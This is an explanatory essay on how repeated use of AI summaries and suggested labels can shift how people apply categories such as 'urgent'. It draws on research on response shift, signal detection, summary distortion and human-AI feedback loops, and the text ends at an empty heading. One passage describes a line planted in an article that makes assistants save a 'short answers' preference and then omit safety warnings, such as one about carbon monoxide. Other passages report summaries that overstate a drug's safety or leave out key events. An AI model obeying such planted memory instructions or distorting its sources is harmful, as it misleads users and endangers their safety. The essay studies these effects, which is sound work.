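# Interpretation drift in human–AI teams: how repeated use of machine summaries and decisions changes what categories, instructions and standards mean

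## What interpretation drift is and how it differs from other kinds of change

Interpretation drift is a gradual change in how people apply a category, an instruction or a standard whose wording has stayed the same. For example, a handbook's definition of "urgent" may stay the same for years while the people who use it come to mark different cases as urgent. Research on interpretation drift is scattered across psychology, organisational studies, health surveys and work on how people use software, where it goes by several names.

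An AI system that summarises cases or suggests labels for them could start or speed up such a change. As of August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily, according to Gallup's running tally of workplace use, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those figures count every kind of use, so the share who sort or grade cases with AI is smaller. Kemp (2026) reports in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users say they now spend less time searching and writing.

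Take an invented team of eight who handle complaints at a gas and electricity supplier. Their rule says that a complaint is urgent if the customer may come to harm unless somebody acts within a day. An AI system condenses each complaint to three lines and suggests "urgent" or "not urgent". A member of the team reads the summary, opens the full complaint if they want to, and decides. In the first January the team marks 20% of complaints urgent. In the next January it marks 30%, and nobody has touched the rule. Several things could explain the rise:

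- The complaints got worse. A hard winter or a bad batch of boilers would do it.
- The staff changed. Three people left, and their replacements were more cautious from their first day.
- The model changed. The vendor updated the system behind the same product name, and the new version suggests "urgent" more often.
- The difference is noise. People label the same case differently on different days, and two months can differ for that reason alone.
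- The team got better at the job and now catches dangerous cases that it used to miss.
- "Urgent" has come to cover other cases than it did.

Only the last of these is interpretation drift, and the monthly percentage cannot tell it from the rest.

The rival explanations are not far-fetched. On model change, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, point to earlier tests of ChatGPT's underlying model, which handled several tasks differently in June 2023 than it had in March. Their own study turns the problem round by holding the models fixed. It uses Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models and may vote that both are bad. For fourteen pairs of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. People who joined later were harsher from their first recorded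 vote, which is the new-staff explanation at work. But the same voters also grew harsher over the months, so turnover cannot account for all of it. (The study identifies voters by network address, so a shared office may count as one voter.)

People most easily underrate noise as an explanation for changes in judgement. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate the same human-written research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, among a changing set of AI-generated ideas. The average score rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which was too little for a sample of that size to rule out no change. The weight that the researchers gave to originality, clarity and the other criteria also held steady. Individual scores were much less stable. Test–retest reliability, which measures how closely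 a person's repeated judgements of the same item agree, was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. One researcher's score would have had to move by about 4.4 points to be confidently considered a real change of view. Despite the paper's title, these results are better evidence of inconsistency, which moves judgements in both directions, than of drift, which moves them in one.

### Three ways for a word to move

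If the meaning of "urgent" really has changed, it can have changed in three ways.

In a *threshold shift*, people judge the same quality as before but apply the label at a different point. The complaints team still judges urgency by how much danger the customer is in. A year ago it called a heating failure urgent only in a home with a baby or a frail person, but now it calls any heating failure in winter urgent.

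In *reweighting*, people use the same considerations but give some more weight than before and others less. Suppose the team has always judged urgency by the risk of injury and how long the customer has waited, and the AI summaries always begin with the waiting time. After a year of reading them, the team puts a three-week-old complaint about a missed appointment ahead of a new one about a sparking fuse box. The share of complaints judged urgent may stay the same, which is one reason it is a poor measure of drift.

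*Redefinition* means that the word now stands for something different. "Urgent" has come to mean that the customer is likely to leave or call a newspaper, so a furious email about a late refund qualifies but a polite letter about a faint smell of gas does not.

These forms can overlap. If waiting time gains so much weight that the risk of injury no longer counts, "urgent" has come to mean "old", and the reweighting has become a redefinition. The distinction is still useful because each form needs a different remedy. A team can move a threshold back with a few worked examples, but if its members disagree about what the word is for, they have to settle that first.

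The scheme comes from research on workplaces. In the 1970s, consultants ran programmes to improve how organisations functioned, and they judged the results by giving staff the same questionnaire before and after. Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager argued in 1976 that a difference between the two sets of answers could reflect three kinds of change, which they named alpha, beta and gamma. *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* (Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson, 1980) defines all three. Gamma change occurs when people change their basic understanding of what they are rating, so that "peer leadership" means one thing in the first survey and something else in the second. Beta change occurs when a person's internal scale shifts, so that they give some behaviour a 2 the first time and identical behaviour a 3 the second time. Alpha change is the difference that remains once a researcher has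 ruled out the other two, and it is the only kind that reflects a real difference in the workplace.

The order of elimination matters. Asking whether the yardstick has stretched makes sense only if both surveys measured the same thing, so a researcher has to exclude gamma change before testing for beta change, and beta change before believing in alpha change. In the complaints team, worse complaints would be alpha change, a threshold shift is beta change and redefinition is gamma change. (Statistical tests for telling them apart exist, and they need more than two monthly totals.)

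The scheme's separate category for reweighting comes from health research. Doctors had noticed that patients with grave illnesses sometimes reported a stable or even improving quality of life. In *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research*, Sprangers and Schwartz (1999) attributed such reports to *response shift*, in which patients coming to terms with an illness change their internal standards, their values and their idea of what quality of life is. These changes correspond to threshold shift, reweighting and redefinition, respectively. Someone who rates a chronic backache at 5 out of 10 and then passes a kidney stone may rate the same backache at 3, because their idea of the worst pain has changed. Someone who can no longer walk far may come to value friendships more and mobility less.

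Later health researchers defined response shift more strictly, saying it is present when change in what the questions were meant to measure does not fully explain the change in people's answers. This definition carries over well to a team of labellers. The team can also relabel a complaint from last January because it is still on file, whereas nobody can re-examine the private state a patient rated.

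Drift is not always an error. Bedeian and colleagues point out that gamma change may be the whole purpose of a training programme, such as one that gives managers a common understanding of "peer leadership" before they evaluate their staff. If the complaints team had learned from a near-fatal case that a heating failure endangers more people than anyone had assumed, its wider use of "urgent" would be an improvement. The figures for the two Januaries would still measure different things, and a manager who did not know about the change would misread them.

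### Threshold and sensitivity

Distinguishing a moved threshold from better judgement requires signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study the senses. The primer in *Beyond detection rate* describes the evidence for a yes-or-no decision as lying along a single line. Cases that contain the signal tend to lie further along the line than cases that do not, but the two groups overlap. The observer picks a threshold on the line and answers "yes" to everything beyond it. A "yes" is a hit if the case contains the signal and a false alarm if it does not.

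For the complaints team the line runs from trivial to dangerous, and the upright stroke marks the threshold:

```
First January:  rude call · late refund · no hot water | no heating · smell of gas
Next January:   rude call · late refund | no hot water · no heating · smell of gas
```

The team ranks the five complaints in the same order both times. Only the stroke has moved.

*Sensitivity* is how well the observer tells the two kinds of case apart, wherever the threshold lies. It is usually measured by d′, which equals z(H) − z(F). Suppose the team labels 50 old complaints, chosen so that 25 turned out to need action within a day and 25 did not. H is the share of the first group that the team marks urgent, and F is the share of the second group that it marks urgent. The function z converts each share into a distance from the mean of a normal curve, measured in standard deviations.

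| | Urgent complaints marked urgent | Other complaints marked urgent | Total marked urgent | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First January | 15 of 25 | 5 of 25 | 20 | 1.10 |
| Next January, if the threshold fell | 20 of 25 | 10 of 25 | 30 | 1.10 |
| Next January, if judgement improved | 20 of 25 | 5 of 25 | 25 | 1.68 |

The counts in the middle row come from a worked example in *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments*. The total rises in both versions of the next January. With a lower threshold, the team catches five more dangerous complaints but also raises five more false alarms, and it is no better than before at telling dangerous complaints from the rest. With better judgement, it catches the same five without raising any more false alarms.

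A lower threshold may still be the right choice. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* notes that observers can adjust their threshold to the payoffs. If a missed gas leak does far more harm than a wasted visit, a team should accept many wasted visits.

The method has two weaknesses for this purpose. First, it needs an answer key, which embodies one meaning of the word. If "urgent" has come to mean "likely to call a newspaper", a test against the old key will show fewer hits and more false alarms, and the team will seem to have lost skill when it is in fact using a different meaning. Second, a case can move along the line while the threshold stays the same. In Chen and colleagues' model of a vote, a visitor rejects both answers when the better one falls below an acceptance threshold. Rejections therefore rise if the threshold rises or if the visitor reads more closely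 and notices more flaws, and Chen and colleagues count both as becoming pickier. In the complaints team, a summary that spells out every possible hazard could make each complaint look more serious without moving the threshold.

### One case, or the cases after it

Much research on AI advice examines how the advice affects the case a person is currently deciding. A system might suggest "urgent", for instance, and an employee who was leaning the other way accepts that label. Researchers have good ways to measure this *one-time influence*. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) takes cases where a person's first decision disagreed with the AI and calculates how often people then accepted correct advice and how often they accepted incorrect advice. Neither rate measures how the same person would judge the next case alone.

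*Carry-over* is a change that appears in judgements people make before seeing the machine's output, or without it. Suppose the complaints system breaks down for a week in the second January. If the share of urgent labels falls back to 20%, the year's rise came from how staff used the suggestions. If it stays near 30% for a similar run of complaints, the change has carried over into the staff's own judgements.

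A one-time influence can look like drift in the monthly figures. Suppose the system has always suggested "urgent" more often than the staff would, and the staff accept half of its suggestions in spring and nearly all of them by winter. The share of cases marked urgent will rise month after month, even though nobody's own idea of urgency has changed. Whether an effect grows is also separate from whether it lasts. An effect may build up over weeks and disappear on the first day without the tool, or it may appear after a single session and last.

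That imitation is a form of over-reliance on automation, which people easily confuse with drift. Over-reliance means accepting machine output that one ought to have questioned. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) puts it in the language of signal detection, with errors in AI-assisted work as the signal and the person who checks the work as the observer. The best threshold for making a correction is a likelihood ratio of

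β* = (P(true) ÷ P(error)) × ((V_CR + C_FA) ÷ (V_H + C_M))

Here P(true) and P(error) are the shares of true and unsupported statements, V_CR is the value of leaving a true statement alone, C_FA is the cost of changing one needlessly, V_H is the value of catching an error, and C_M is the cost of missing one. A lower β* means that the checker should step in on weaker evidence, and β* falls as C_M rises. Someone who over-relies on the machine sets their threshold above β*, so they wait for stronger evidence than the stakes justify.

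The threshold in that formula determines when a person doubts the machine, while the threshold that drifts determines what they count as urgent. Over-reliance is measured against the right answer, and drift against the person's own earlier practice. Suppose one employee accepts every AI suggestion without checking it but, when given a stack of complaints and no AI, labels them just as she did a year ago. She over-relies on the AI but has not drifted. Her colleague overrules a third of the suggestions but now treats any heating failure as urgent when he works alone. He has drifted, whether or not he also over-relies.

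### Neighbouring names

Several recent terms partly overlap with interpretation drift. *Criteria drift* is a change in people's evaluation criteria as they grade AI outputs. Shankar and colleagues introduced the term in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), and *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) still uses it. Chen and colleagues use *evaluation drift* to describe a pattern on Chatbot Arena, where verdicts on whether an answer was good enough grew harsher, while choices between two answers showed no trend in 2024. *Alignment drift*, as Yao uses it in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (2026), is a change in the machine, in which a chatbot's replies depend less and less on the user's current message and more on the conversation history.

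*Cognitive drift* is the widest of these terms. Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) propose it in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, as part of a framework for long-term chatbot use. In their account, a user's existing beliefs shape the questions, the user hands over some of the mental effort and tends to trust the reply, and the chatbot fits its replies to the user, often by agreeing. Over many rounds, the range of questions narrows, and the user's confidence can rise without any new information. The researchers call this mutual shaping *entanglement*. They define drift as a gradual and often unnoticed move away from a baseline, towards a state that would not typically arise without the interaction. Cognitive drift covers changes in people's beliefs, the confidence they require and what they accept as evidence. *Behavioural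 drift* covers changes in which tasks they delegate, how often they verify and what they act on.

The framework applies to individual users, to groups such as families and organisations, and to whole populations. The group level is the most relevant to teams. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues expect that if one member checks results less and passes them on in conversation, the other members' standard of evidence will fall too, even among those who don't use the system.

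The framework is a set of conjectures with no new data. Its illustrations are single incidents, such as a lawyer citing nonexistent court cases, rather than slow changes traced from a measured starting point. Part of the mechanism also depends on a chatbot that remembers its user and tends to agree with them, so that part does not apply to a tool that gives everyone the same three-line summary. The definition of drift is still useful because it sets a demanding test. To show that AI changed what the complaints team meant by "urgent", someone would have to compare the team's usage at the end of the year with that of a similar team that had handled similar complaints without AI over the same period.

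## How summaries change what readers take the source to say

A summary can change how people apply a rule without anyone editing the rule. A model selects part of the source, condenses it and rewords it. The reader remembers the summary's version and may never open the original. When the reader later uses the summary to write something new, such as an email or a training slide, whatever the model left out is missing there too.

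### A rule loses its exception

Suppose the complaints team's handbook has a note on missed appointments:

> A missed appointment is normally not urgent. Treat it as urgent if the customer depends on powered medical equipment.

A new employee asks an AI system to summarize the handbook in one page, and its note on missed appointments becomes "Missed appointments are not urgent." That sentence is easier to remember, and it is right about most missed appointments. But it leaves out the exception, which was the one situation in which staff must act differently. It also leaves out the word "normally", which let staff act differently for reasons the handbook's writer had not foreseen.

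| Missed appointment | Someone who read the handbook | Someone who read the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Annual boiler service | Not urgent | Not urgent |
| Power repair for a customer who uses an oxygen machine at home | Urgent, because of the exception | Not urgent |
| Visit to inspect a meter that now smells of burning | Urgent, because "normally" leaves room for judgement | Not urgent |

If the team gets 100 complaints about missed appointments in a month and five of them involve a risk of injury, the summary labels the other 95 correctly but mislabels all five. A manager who checked ten at random would probably find at most one mistake.

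A few months later, the same employee uses the one-page version to prepare a slide for new staff. The slide lists missed appointments, late refunds and wrong bills under "Not urgent". New staff then learn to judge urgency by the type of complaint, although the handbook still defines it by whether the customer may come to harm.

Showing the staff the original note is one way to tell whether their interpretation has drifted or they have simply been following a bad copy. If they then mark the oxygen user's complaint urgent at once, they understood urgency as before and only their information was wrong. If they still consider a missed appointment minor, "urgent" has been redefined to mean a type of complaint.

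### What models leave out

Models drop qualifiers, at least when they summarise science. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with their sources, 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it made a claim about a whole category of people or things without saying how many, reported results in the present tense, or recommended an action.

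One of their examples concerns dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The original abstract concluded that a weekly dose beat a placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, changed this to a claim that the drug is "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in such patients. This version omitted the weekly dose, the 26 weeks and the placebo, and called the drug safe although the original conclusion did not mention safety.

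Across all the models, the odds of a generalised conclusion were twice as high in the summaries as in the abstracts. But the models differed widely in their results for 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a generalised conclusion.

| Model | Generalised conclusions after a plain request for a summary | After a request that also warned against inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
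| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more likely in summaries from every model they tried it on except Claude, whose summaries did not differ significantly from the originals in any version tested. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

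It would be natural to blame compression itself, since something has to go. But the researchers also looked at summaries that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, and these were not significantly more general than the articles they described. Summaries of the same articles by three models had almost five times the odds of a generalised conclusion. (Experts writing for other experts are a demanding comparison. A university press office might have done worse.)

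The direction of the errors matters more for drift than their number. Given a plain request, ChatGPT-4o broadened the conclusions of 48 of the 100 medical abstracts and narrowed those of three. When a model's errors nearly always broaden conclusions, they push every reader the same way, and reading more summaries does not cancel them out. If a model added and dropped qualifiers equally often, a team that relied on it would become inconsistent but would not tend towards broader or narrower readings.

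The rates include changes few readers would notice, because a change of tense, such as "was associated" becoming "is associated", was enough for a summary to count as broader. Peters and Chin-Yee also did not judge whether the broader claims were justified. They tested their newest models in March 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to how current models perform. Changes like the dulaglutide example remain a concern despite these limitations, because a reader of the summary would treat patients whom the trial had not covered.

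A standing request for short text can also make an assistant leave out warnings. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) examines assistants that store a user's preferences and apply them to later answers. In one experiment, an article the assistant read contained a line asking it to remember that the user "prefers short, simple answers". Gemini and DeepSeek saved this every time. The omission rate for safety-critical points in their later answers then rose by 43 percentage points to 65% for Gemini, and by 17 points to 24% for DeepSeek. Two other models, which rarely or never saved the line, showed no change.

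In one example from the same work, a user whose power is out asks where to put a petrol generator to keep it out of the rain, and the assistant's memory records that the user has an attached garage. With a planted preference in its memory, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered in five words and did not warn against running the generator in the garage, where carbon monoxide could kill the household. The work tested answers to questions rather than summaries, but a tool limited to three lines per complaint also has little room for warnings.

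Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes a study in which Alessa and colleagues ran six models on material that included 1,000 reviews of electronics and 1,000 media interviews. They measured how much the models shifted the sentiment of a text and how much they over-relied on its earlier parts. Workplace rules tend to state the general case first and the exceptions last, so a summary biased towards the beginning would give the exceptions too little weight.

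Alessa and colleagues also found that people who read positive AI summaries of product reviews said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time, compared with 52.3% for people who read the original reviews. The gap is large, but it is based on stated intentions. The shift in tone may not explain all of it, because summaries are also shorter and tidier than the original reviews. The experiment shows a one-time influence, since people were asked about the product they had just read about.

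### Whether the summary comes first

The complaints team reads the summary before the complaint, and may not read the complaint at all. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that order makes a difference. In the study, 278 people in the United States imagined buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and some bin bags. Participants first saw each product's description. Half then saw an AI summary followed by customer reviews, and the other half saw the reviews before the summary. After each stage, they rated how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it.

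Both the summaries and the reviews were either positive or negative, so they sometimes agreed and sometimes conflicted. The positive summaries came from Amazon. The researchers made the negative ones by reversing each point in the positive ones, for example by changing a camera's fast autofocus to slow.

Participants moved towards the view given in the summary, and negative summaries moved them further than positive ones. Summaries had more influence when they came before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the two conflicted, participants sided more with the reviews. Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They describe the source participants saw first as an anchor, and say that only the reviews could move people away from it.

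For the complaints team this is fairly good news, since it suggests that the original text can undo a misleading first impression. But the experiment put the reviews in front of everybody, whereas an employee with forty complaints to get through may not open the full text. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who saw an AI summary were less likely to click on the links that followed. (Giving staff access to the source is therefore only part of a remedy.)

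People also can't reliably report how much a summary has swayed them. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summary, even when the summary had changed their ratings more. A manager who asked the complaints team whether the summaries affected its decisions could get a sincere but wrong answer.

### What people remember afterwards

Someone who has seen the original can still later remember the summary's version instead. *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, September 2026) reports an audit of AI summaries and an experiment on memory. Both used short animated videos in which a red car approaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian. The two versions differed only in the sign at the junction, which was a stop sign in one and a yield sign (the American "give way") in the other.

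For the audit, the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for a factual, neutral summary of at least 300 words. Each model summarised each video five times, producing 20 summaries. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that 19 of the 20 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the central details, and 60% of them contained things that were not in the video, such as extra pedestrians.

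Twenty summaries of two animated clips cannot give a general error rate, as the researchers acknowledge. The models also had to interpret moving images, so the figures do not apply to summaries of written complaints. The results do show that a long, fluent summary can omit the only important event.

In the memory experiment, 331 people completed both sessions. In the first, they watched one of the videos. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary of it and answered twelve two-choice questions. The key question was whether the sign was a stop sign or a yield sign.

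The researchers themselves introduced the error in the misleading summaries, editing AI-generated text so that people who had seen a stop sign read about a yield sign, and vice versa. The experiment therefore tests how one plausible error affects a reader, but not the effects of the omissions and inventions that the audit had found.

Among people whose summary matched the video, 83.6% remembered the sign correctly, compared with 44.8% of those given a misleading summary. More than half of the misled group chose the sign from the summary. Guessing would have given 50%, so the summary had done more than make them unsure. Participants otherwise remembered the scene well, and 96.6% correctly recalled whether it was day or night.

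Some participants were told that an AI had written the summary and others that a person had. According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), this made no difference to how often they accepted the false detail, and neither did their trust in AI or their familiarity with it. So the effect isn't specific to AI. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that misleading information can alter what witnesses report, and the stop and yield signs come from a 1978 study by Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns. AI does change how many summaries people read about things they have seen themselves.

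It is less clear that the summary overwrote anyone's memory. A participant who never noticed the sign and sensibly relied on the summary would give the same wrong answer as one whose memory had changed. The timing also favoured a large effect, because Sim and colleagues tested people in the same session in which they read the summary. Loftus and her colleagues found that misleading information had a larger effect just before a test than straight after the event. Sim and colleagues measured a one-time influence on the memory of one event, which might have faded within a week.

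Misleading summaries may affect more than what readers remember about the altered detail. The Deccan Herald describes research by Pataranutaporn and colleagues in which people who received misleading AI summaries or chats also remembered less of the true information they had read and were less confident in what they did remember.

Even a summary without errors may leave people with less to go on. Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources* reports seven experiments with more than 10,000 people, who learned about topics such as gardening and health from a chatbot or from an ordinary web search. The chatbot users learned faster. When they later gave advice on the topic, they offered fewer concrete facts, and their advice was more alike. Concrete facts are what an exception consists of. If the complaints team behaved in the same way, its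 members would remember that missed appointments can wait and forget about the oxygen machine. (The similarity of the advice also bears on how wording spreads among colleagues.)

These experiments are about facts, and a category such as "urgent" is not a fact about one event. Summaries probably affect such categories through precedent. People often decide whether a new complaint is urgent by comparing it with old ones they remember. If they remember the old ones as inaccurate summaries described them, they may judge the new one differently. This is a plausible way for changes in memory to cause drift, but none of these experiments tested it.

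### When the next document starts from the summary

In the 1930s the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people retell a story in a chain, each working from the previous person's version. The stories became simpler and their meaning shifted. Acharjee, Aich and colleagues (2025), in *Who Remembers What?*, repeated the idea with summaries. They built 700 chains from more than 200 paragraphs taken from news articles, medical abstracts, legal cases and other sources. In some chains, five people each wrote a summary of 50 to 60 words, having seen only the summary before theirs. In others, a language model did all five steps. The mixed chains had only two steps, in which a person wrote a summary and a model rewrote it, or a model went first and a person second.

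Software scored the results. Acharjee and colleagues introduced three measures, each an average over the steps in a chain:

- The *information degradation rate* is 1 minus the similarity in meaning between each text and the one before it. In their illustration, a faithful rewording has a similarity of 0.95 and a distorted one that follows it has 0.78, so the rate is (0.05 + 0.22) ÷ 2 = 0.135.
- The *cascaded hallucination propagation index* is 1 minus the probability that the original source supports the text. It rises when invented content enters the chain and stays there.
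- *Meaning preservation entropy* is the sum of −p log p over the facts in the source, where p is the probability that a fact has survived. It is meant to show how uncertain the survival of the facts is.

They also used standard measures, including *entailment*, the degree to which the final summary follows logically from the source.

| Chain | Steps | Degradation rate (lower is better) | Hallucination index (lower is better) | Entailment (higher is better) |
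|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 5 | 0.243 | 0.543 | 0.457 |
| One model only (range for five models) | 5 | 0.113–0.206 | 0.178–0.337 | 0.663–0.822 |
| Person, then model | 2 | 0.230 | 0.198 | 0.802 |
| Model, then person | 2 | 0.245 | 0.181 | 0.819 |

On all three measures, the chains of people did worse than the five-step chains of models. The paper's conclusion that chains of models drifted most contradicts its own figures. Meaning also drifted when people did all the summarising, as the top row shows.

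Acharjee and colleagues also conclude that a model refining a human summary tends to preserve meaning well and can even improve on what the person wrote. Those chains do score well on the hallucination index and on entailment. But the mixed chains had only two steps, so they did better on both than chains of five people, as expected. Whether the person or the model went last also made little difference. Chains that ended with a model did slightly better on the degradation rate, and those that ended with a person did slightly better on the other two measures in the table.

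There is also a limit on what any refinement could achieve, and it follows from the mathematics that the paper itself uses. Write S for the source, Sₙ for the text after n steps, and I(S; Sₙ) for the information that this text carries about the source. If every writer sees only the previous version, then

I(S; Sₙ) ≤ I(S; Sₙ₋₁)

When a model rewrites a summary without seeing the source, it can keep or lose information about the source, but it cannot add any. A model that receives only "Missed appointments are not urgent" may well improve the wording, but it cannot recover the exception for medical equipment, because the sentence contains no hint of it. The model might add an exception because rules like this often have one, but that would be a guess about the company's policy. The limit is looser for well-known facts, which a model may have learned elsewhere, but it is unlikely to have learned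 the contents of a company's own handbook that way.

The measures are also poorly suited to detecting lost exceptions. Entailment and the hallucination index check whether the source supports what a summary contains, so omitting a whole sentence need not lower either score. Similarity scores would probably change little if a summary dropped a single word such as "normally". The entropy measure uses −p log p, which is zero both when a fact has certainly survived and when it has certainly been lost, so a chain of summaries that had lost every exception could score very well.

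### How small losses add up

A chain of rewrites could still be dangerous when every step looks reliable, because each step is another chance to lose a qualifier. Suppose each rewrite keeps a given qualifier 90% of the time, and nobody can restore it once it is lost. The chance that it survives five rewrites is then 0.9⁵, or 59%. That chance rises to 77% if each rewrite keeps the qualifier 95% of the time, and falls to 33% at 80%. The note on missed appointments has two qualifiers, "normally" and the exception. If each independently has a 90% chance of surviving each rewrite, the chance that both survive five rewrites is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%.

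The calculation assumes that the risk is the same at every step and for every qualifier, which will not hold in real chains. Some qualifiers are more likely to survive than others. Suppose half of them always survive and the other half survive each rewrite 80% of the time. The average survival rate for the first rewrite is still 90%, but after five rewrites 66% of the qualifiers remain instead of 59%, because those left are increasingly the ones that always survive. Length limits have a similar effect. Cutting a page to three lines forces a lot out, but later rewrites of the same length need not remove anything.

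People can also put qualifiers back. If at each step a colleague who knows the handbook restores a missing qualifier 30% of the time, the chance that it is present after five steps is 77%, and that chance never falls below 75% however long the chain gets. If every writer goes back to the handbook itself, the fifth document is as likely to contain the qualifier as the first.

However, one omission can make another more likely. Once a summary drops the exception for medical equipment, "normally" looks like padding, and the next writer has a good reason to cut it.

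The studies measured altered texts, opinions of a product and memory of one accident, so they don't show that anyone's understanding of "urgent" has changed. The arithmetic above doesn't show this either. To find evidence of interpretation drift, researchers would have to give two groups the full text of a rule and compare how they apply it to the same new cases. One group would have worked from summaries of the rule for some months, while the other would have used the full text throughout.

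## How people learn a machine's way of classifying

A summary affects what its reader knows about a case, but a suggested label goes further and answers the question the reader has to decide. An employee who handles forty complaints a day sees forty suggestions of "urgent" or "not urgent". Each is an example of how the machine distinguishes the two, and in time the employee may start to distinguish them the same way.

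In each pass through the loop, the employee forms a view of a complaint, sees the machine's label, and adjusts how they judge the next complaint. Drift requires that last adjustment, because changing only their answer on the current complaint is a one-time influence.

The simplest way to describe that step is to suppose that each round closes a fixed fraction of the gap between the person and the machine:

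bₙ₊₁ = bₙ + α(m − bₙ)

Here bₙ is the share of complaints the person would mark urgent unaided in round n, m is the share the machine marks urgent, and α is the fraction of the gap that closes in each round. After n rounds, (1 − α)ⁿ of the original gap remains. Suppose the complaints team starts at 20%, the machine marks 40% urgent, and α is 0.1 per month. The team moves fastest at the start, when the gap is widest, reaching 22% after one month, 23.8% after two and about 34% after twelve.

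The formula also implies that colleagues who use the same machine come to classify more alike. If one employee starts at 15% and another at 25%, the gap between them shrinks to less than three points within a year. A manager who treats disagreement among staff as a warning sign would see less and less of it while "urgent" came to cover more and more cases.

None of this depends on whether the machine is right. People who learn from an accurate machine would improve by the same process.

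### A slight lean becomes a strong one

Glickman and Sharot (2024) report the most detailed test of the loop in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They first tested 50 people without AI. Each person saw 100 arrays of twelve faces, each array for half a second, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The faces came from a set that ran in small steps from fully sad to fully happy, so every array had a correct answer, and exactly half of the arrays were more sad. People answered "more sad" 53% of the time, a bias that was strongest in the first quarter of the arrays and had mostly disappeared by the end.

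Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays, half of which were more sad. The network answered "more sad" 65% of the time, a bias of 15 percentage points, compared with 3 points for the people.

To find out why, they trained the same network on other sets of labels.

| Training labels | Share of labels that were correct | Network's lean towards "more sad" |
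|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 100% | 1 point |
| Correct labels with a 3-point lean added | 97% | 3 points |
| People's answers | 63% | 15 points |
| Random labels with a 3-point lean added | 50% | 50 points |

In the bottom row, the labels are random. The faces contain no clue to the label, so the network does best by always giving the more common answer, which matches 53% of the labels. When the labels are accurate, the faces predict the label, and favoring one answer gains nothing. People's answers fall between these extremes. People call a borderline array "sad" slightly more than half the time, so a network that has to pick one answer will pick "sad".

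The same thing could happen with complaints. If staff mark a certain kind of borderline complaint urgent 53 times in 100, a model trained to match them may mark every such complaint urgent. The inconsistency that Zhang and colleagues found in researchers' ratings therefore makes measurement harder and can also allow a model to amplify a slight preference for one label. This applies to models that an organisation trains on its own past labels. A general-purpose language model that follows a written instruction may favour one label for other reasons, and by an amount unrelated to how consistent the staff are.

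### People who learn from the machine

Another 50 people then worked with the trained network. They first judged 150 arrays alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. After that they judged 300 arrays in six blocks. For each array they gave an answer, saw the network's answer for two seconds, and could then change their own. When the network's answer differed from theirs, they changed their answer 33% of the time.

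Those changes are one-time influences. Glickman and Sharot focused more on the first answers, which people gave before they saw the network's view of that array. The share of "more sad" among these rose from 50.7% in the first block to 61.4% in the last, so there was carry-over, and it grew with repetition. The mix of cases can move a category's boundary by itself, but it cannot explain this rise because half of the arrays were more sad throughout.

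The result looks like a threshold shift, with people calling some arrays sad that they would earlier have called happy. The share of arrays they called sad does not by itself show whether they also became better or worse at telling the arrays apart. They had some reason to learn from the network, which was right 66% of the time, slightly more often than the people whose answers had trained it.

The network's share was 65.33%, so the gap was 14.61 points in the first block and 3.89 in the last. If the updating formula applies with the same α at each of the five steps between those blocks, then (1 − α)⁵ = 3.89 ÷ 14.61, which gives an α of about 0.23. The gap would then have shrunk by a little under a quarter with each block of 50 arrays.

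| "More sad" answers (%) | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating formula | 50.7 | 54.1 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 60.3 | 61.4 | 57.0 |
| Straight line | 50.7 | 52.9 | 55.0 | 57.2 | 59.3 | 61.4 | 56.1 |

The measured average was 56.3%, which is nearer to the straight line, and Glickman and Sharot fit a linear trend of about two points per block. But the average has a standard error of 1.1 points, which is too large to distinguish the straight line from the formula. Only a longer experiment would show a clear difference, because the straight line passes the network's own 65% in the eighth block, whereas the formula approaches 65% but never passes it. The calculation illustrates the formula but does not test it, because the first and last blocks determine α.

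Glickman and Sharot also did not train a second network on the answers of people who had learned from the first, so the experiment tested only one round of the feedback loop. Training labels taken from the last block would have had a bias of eleven points, nearly four times the original three.

### Learning from people and learning from machines

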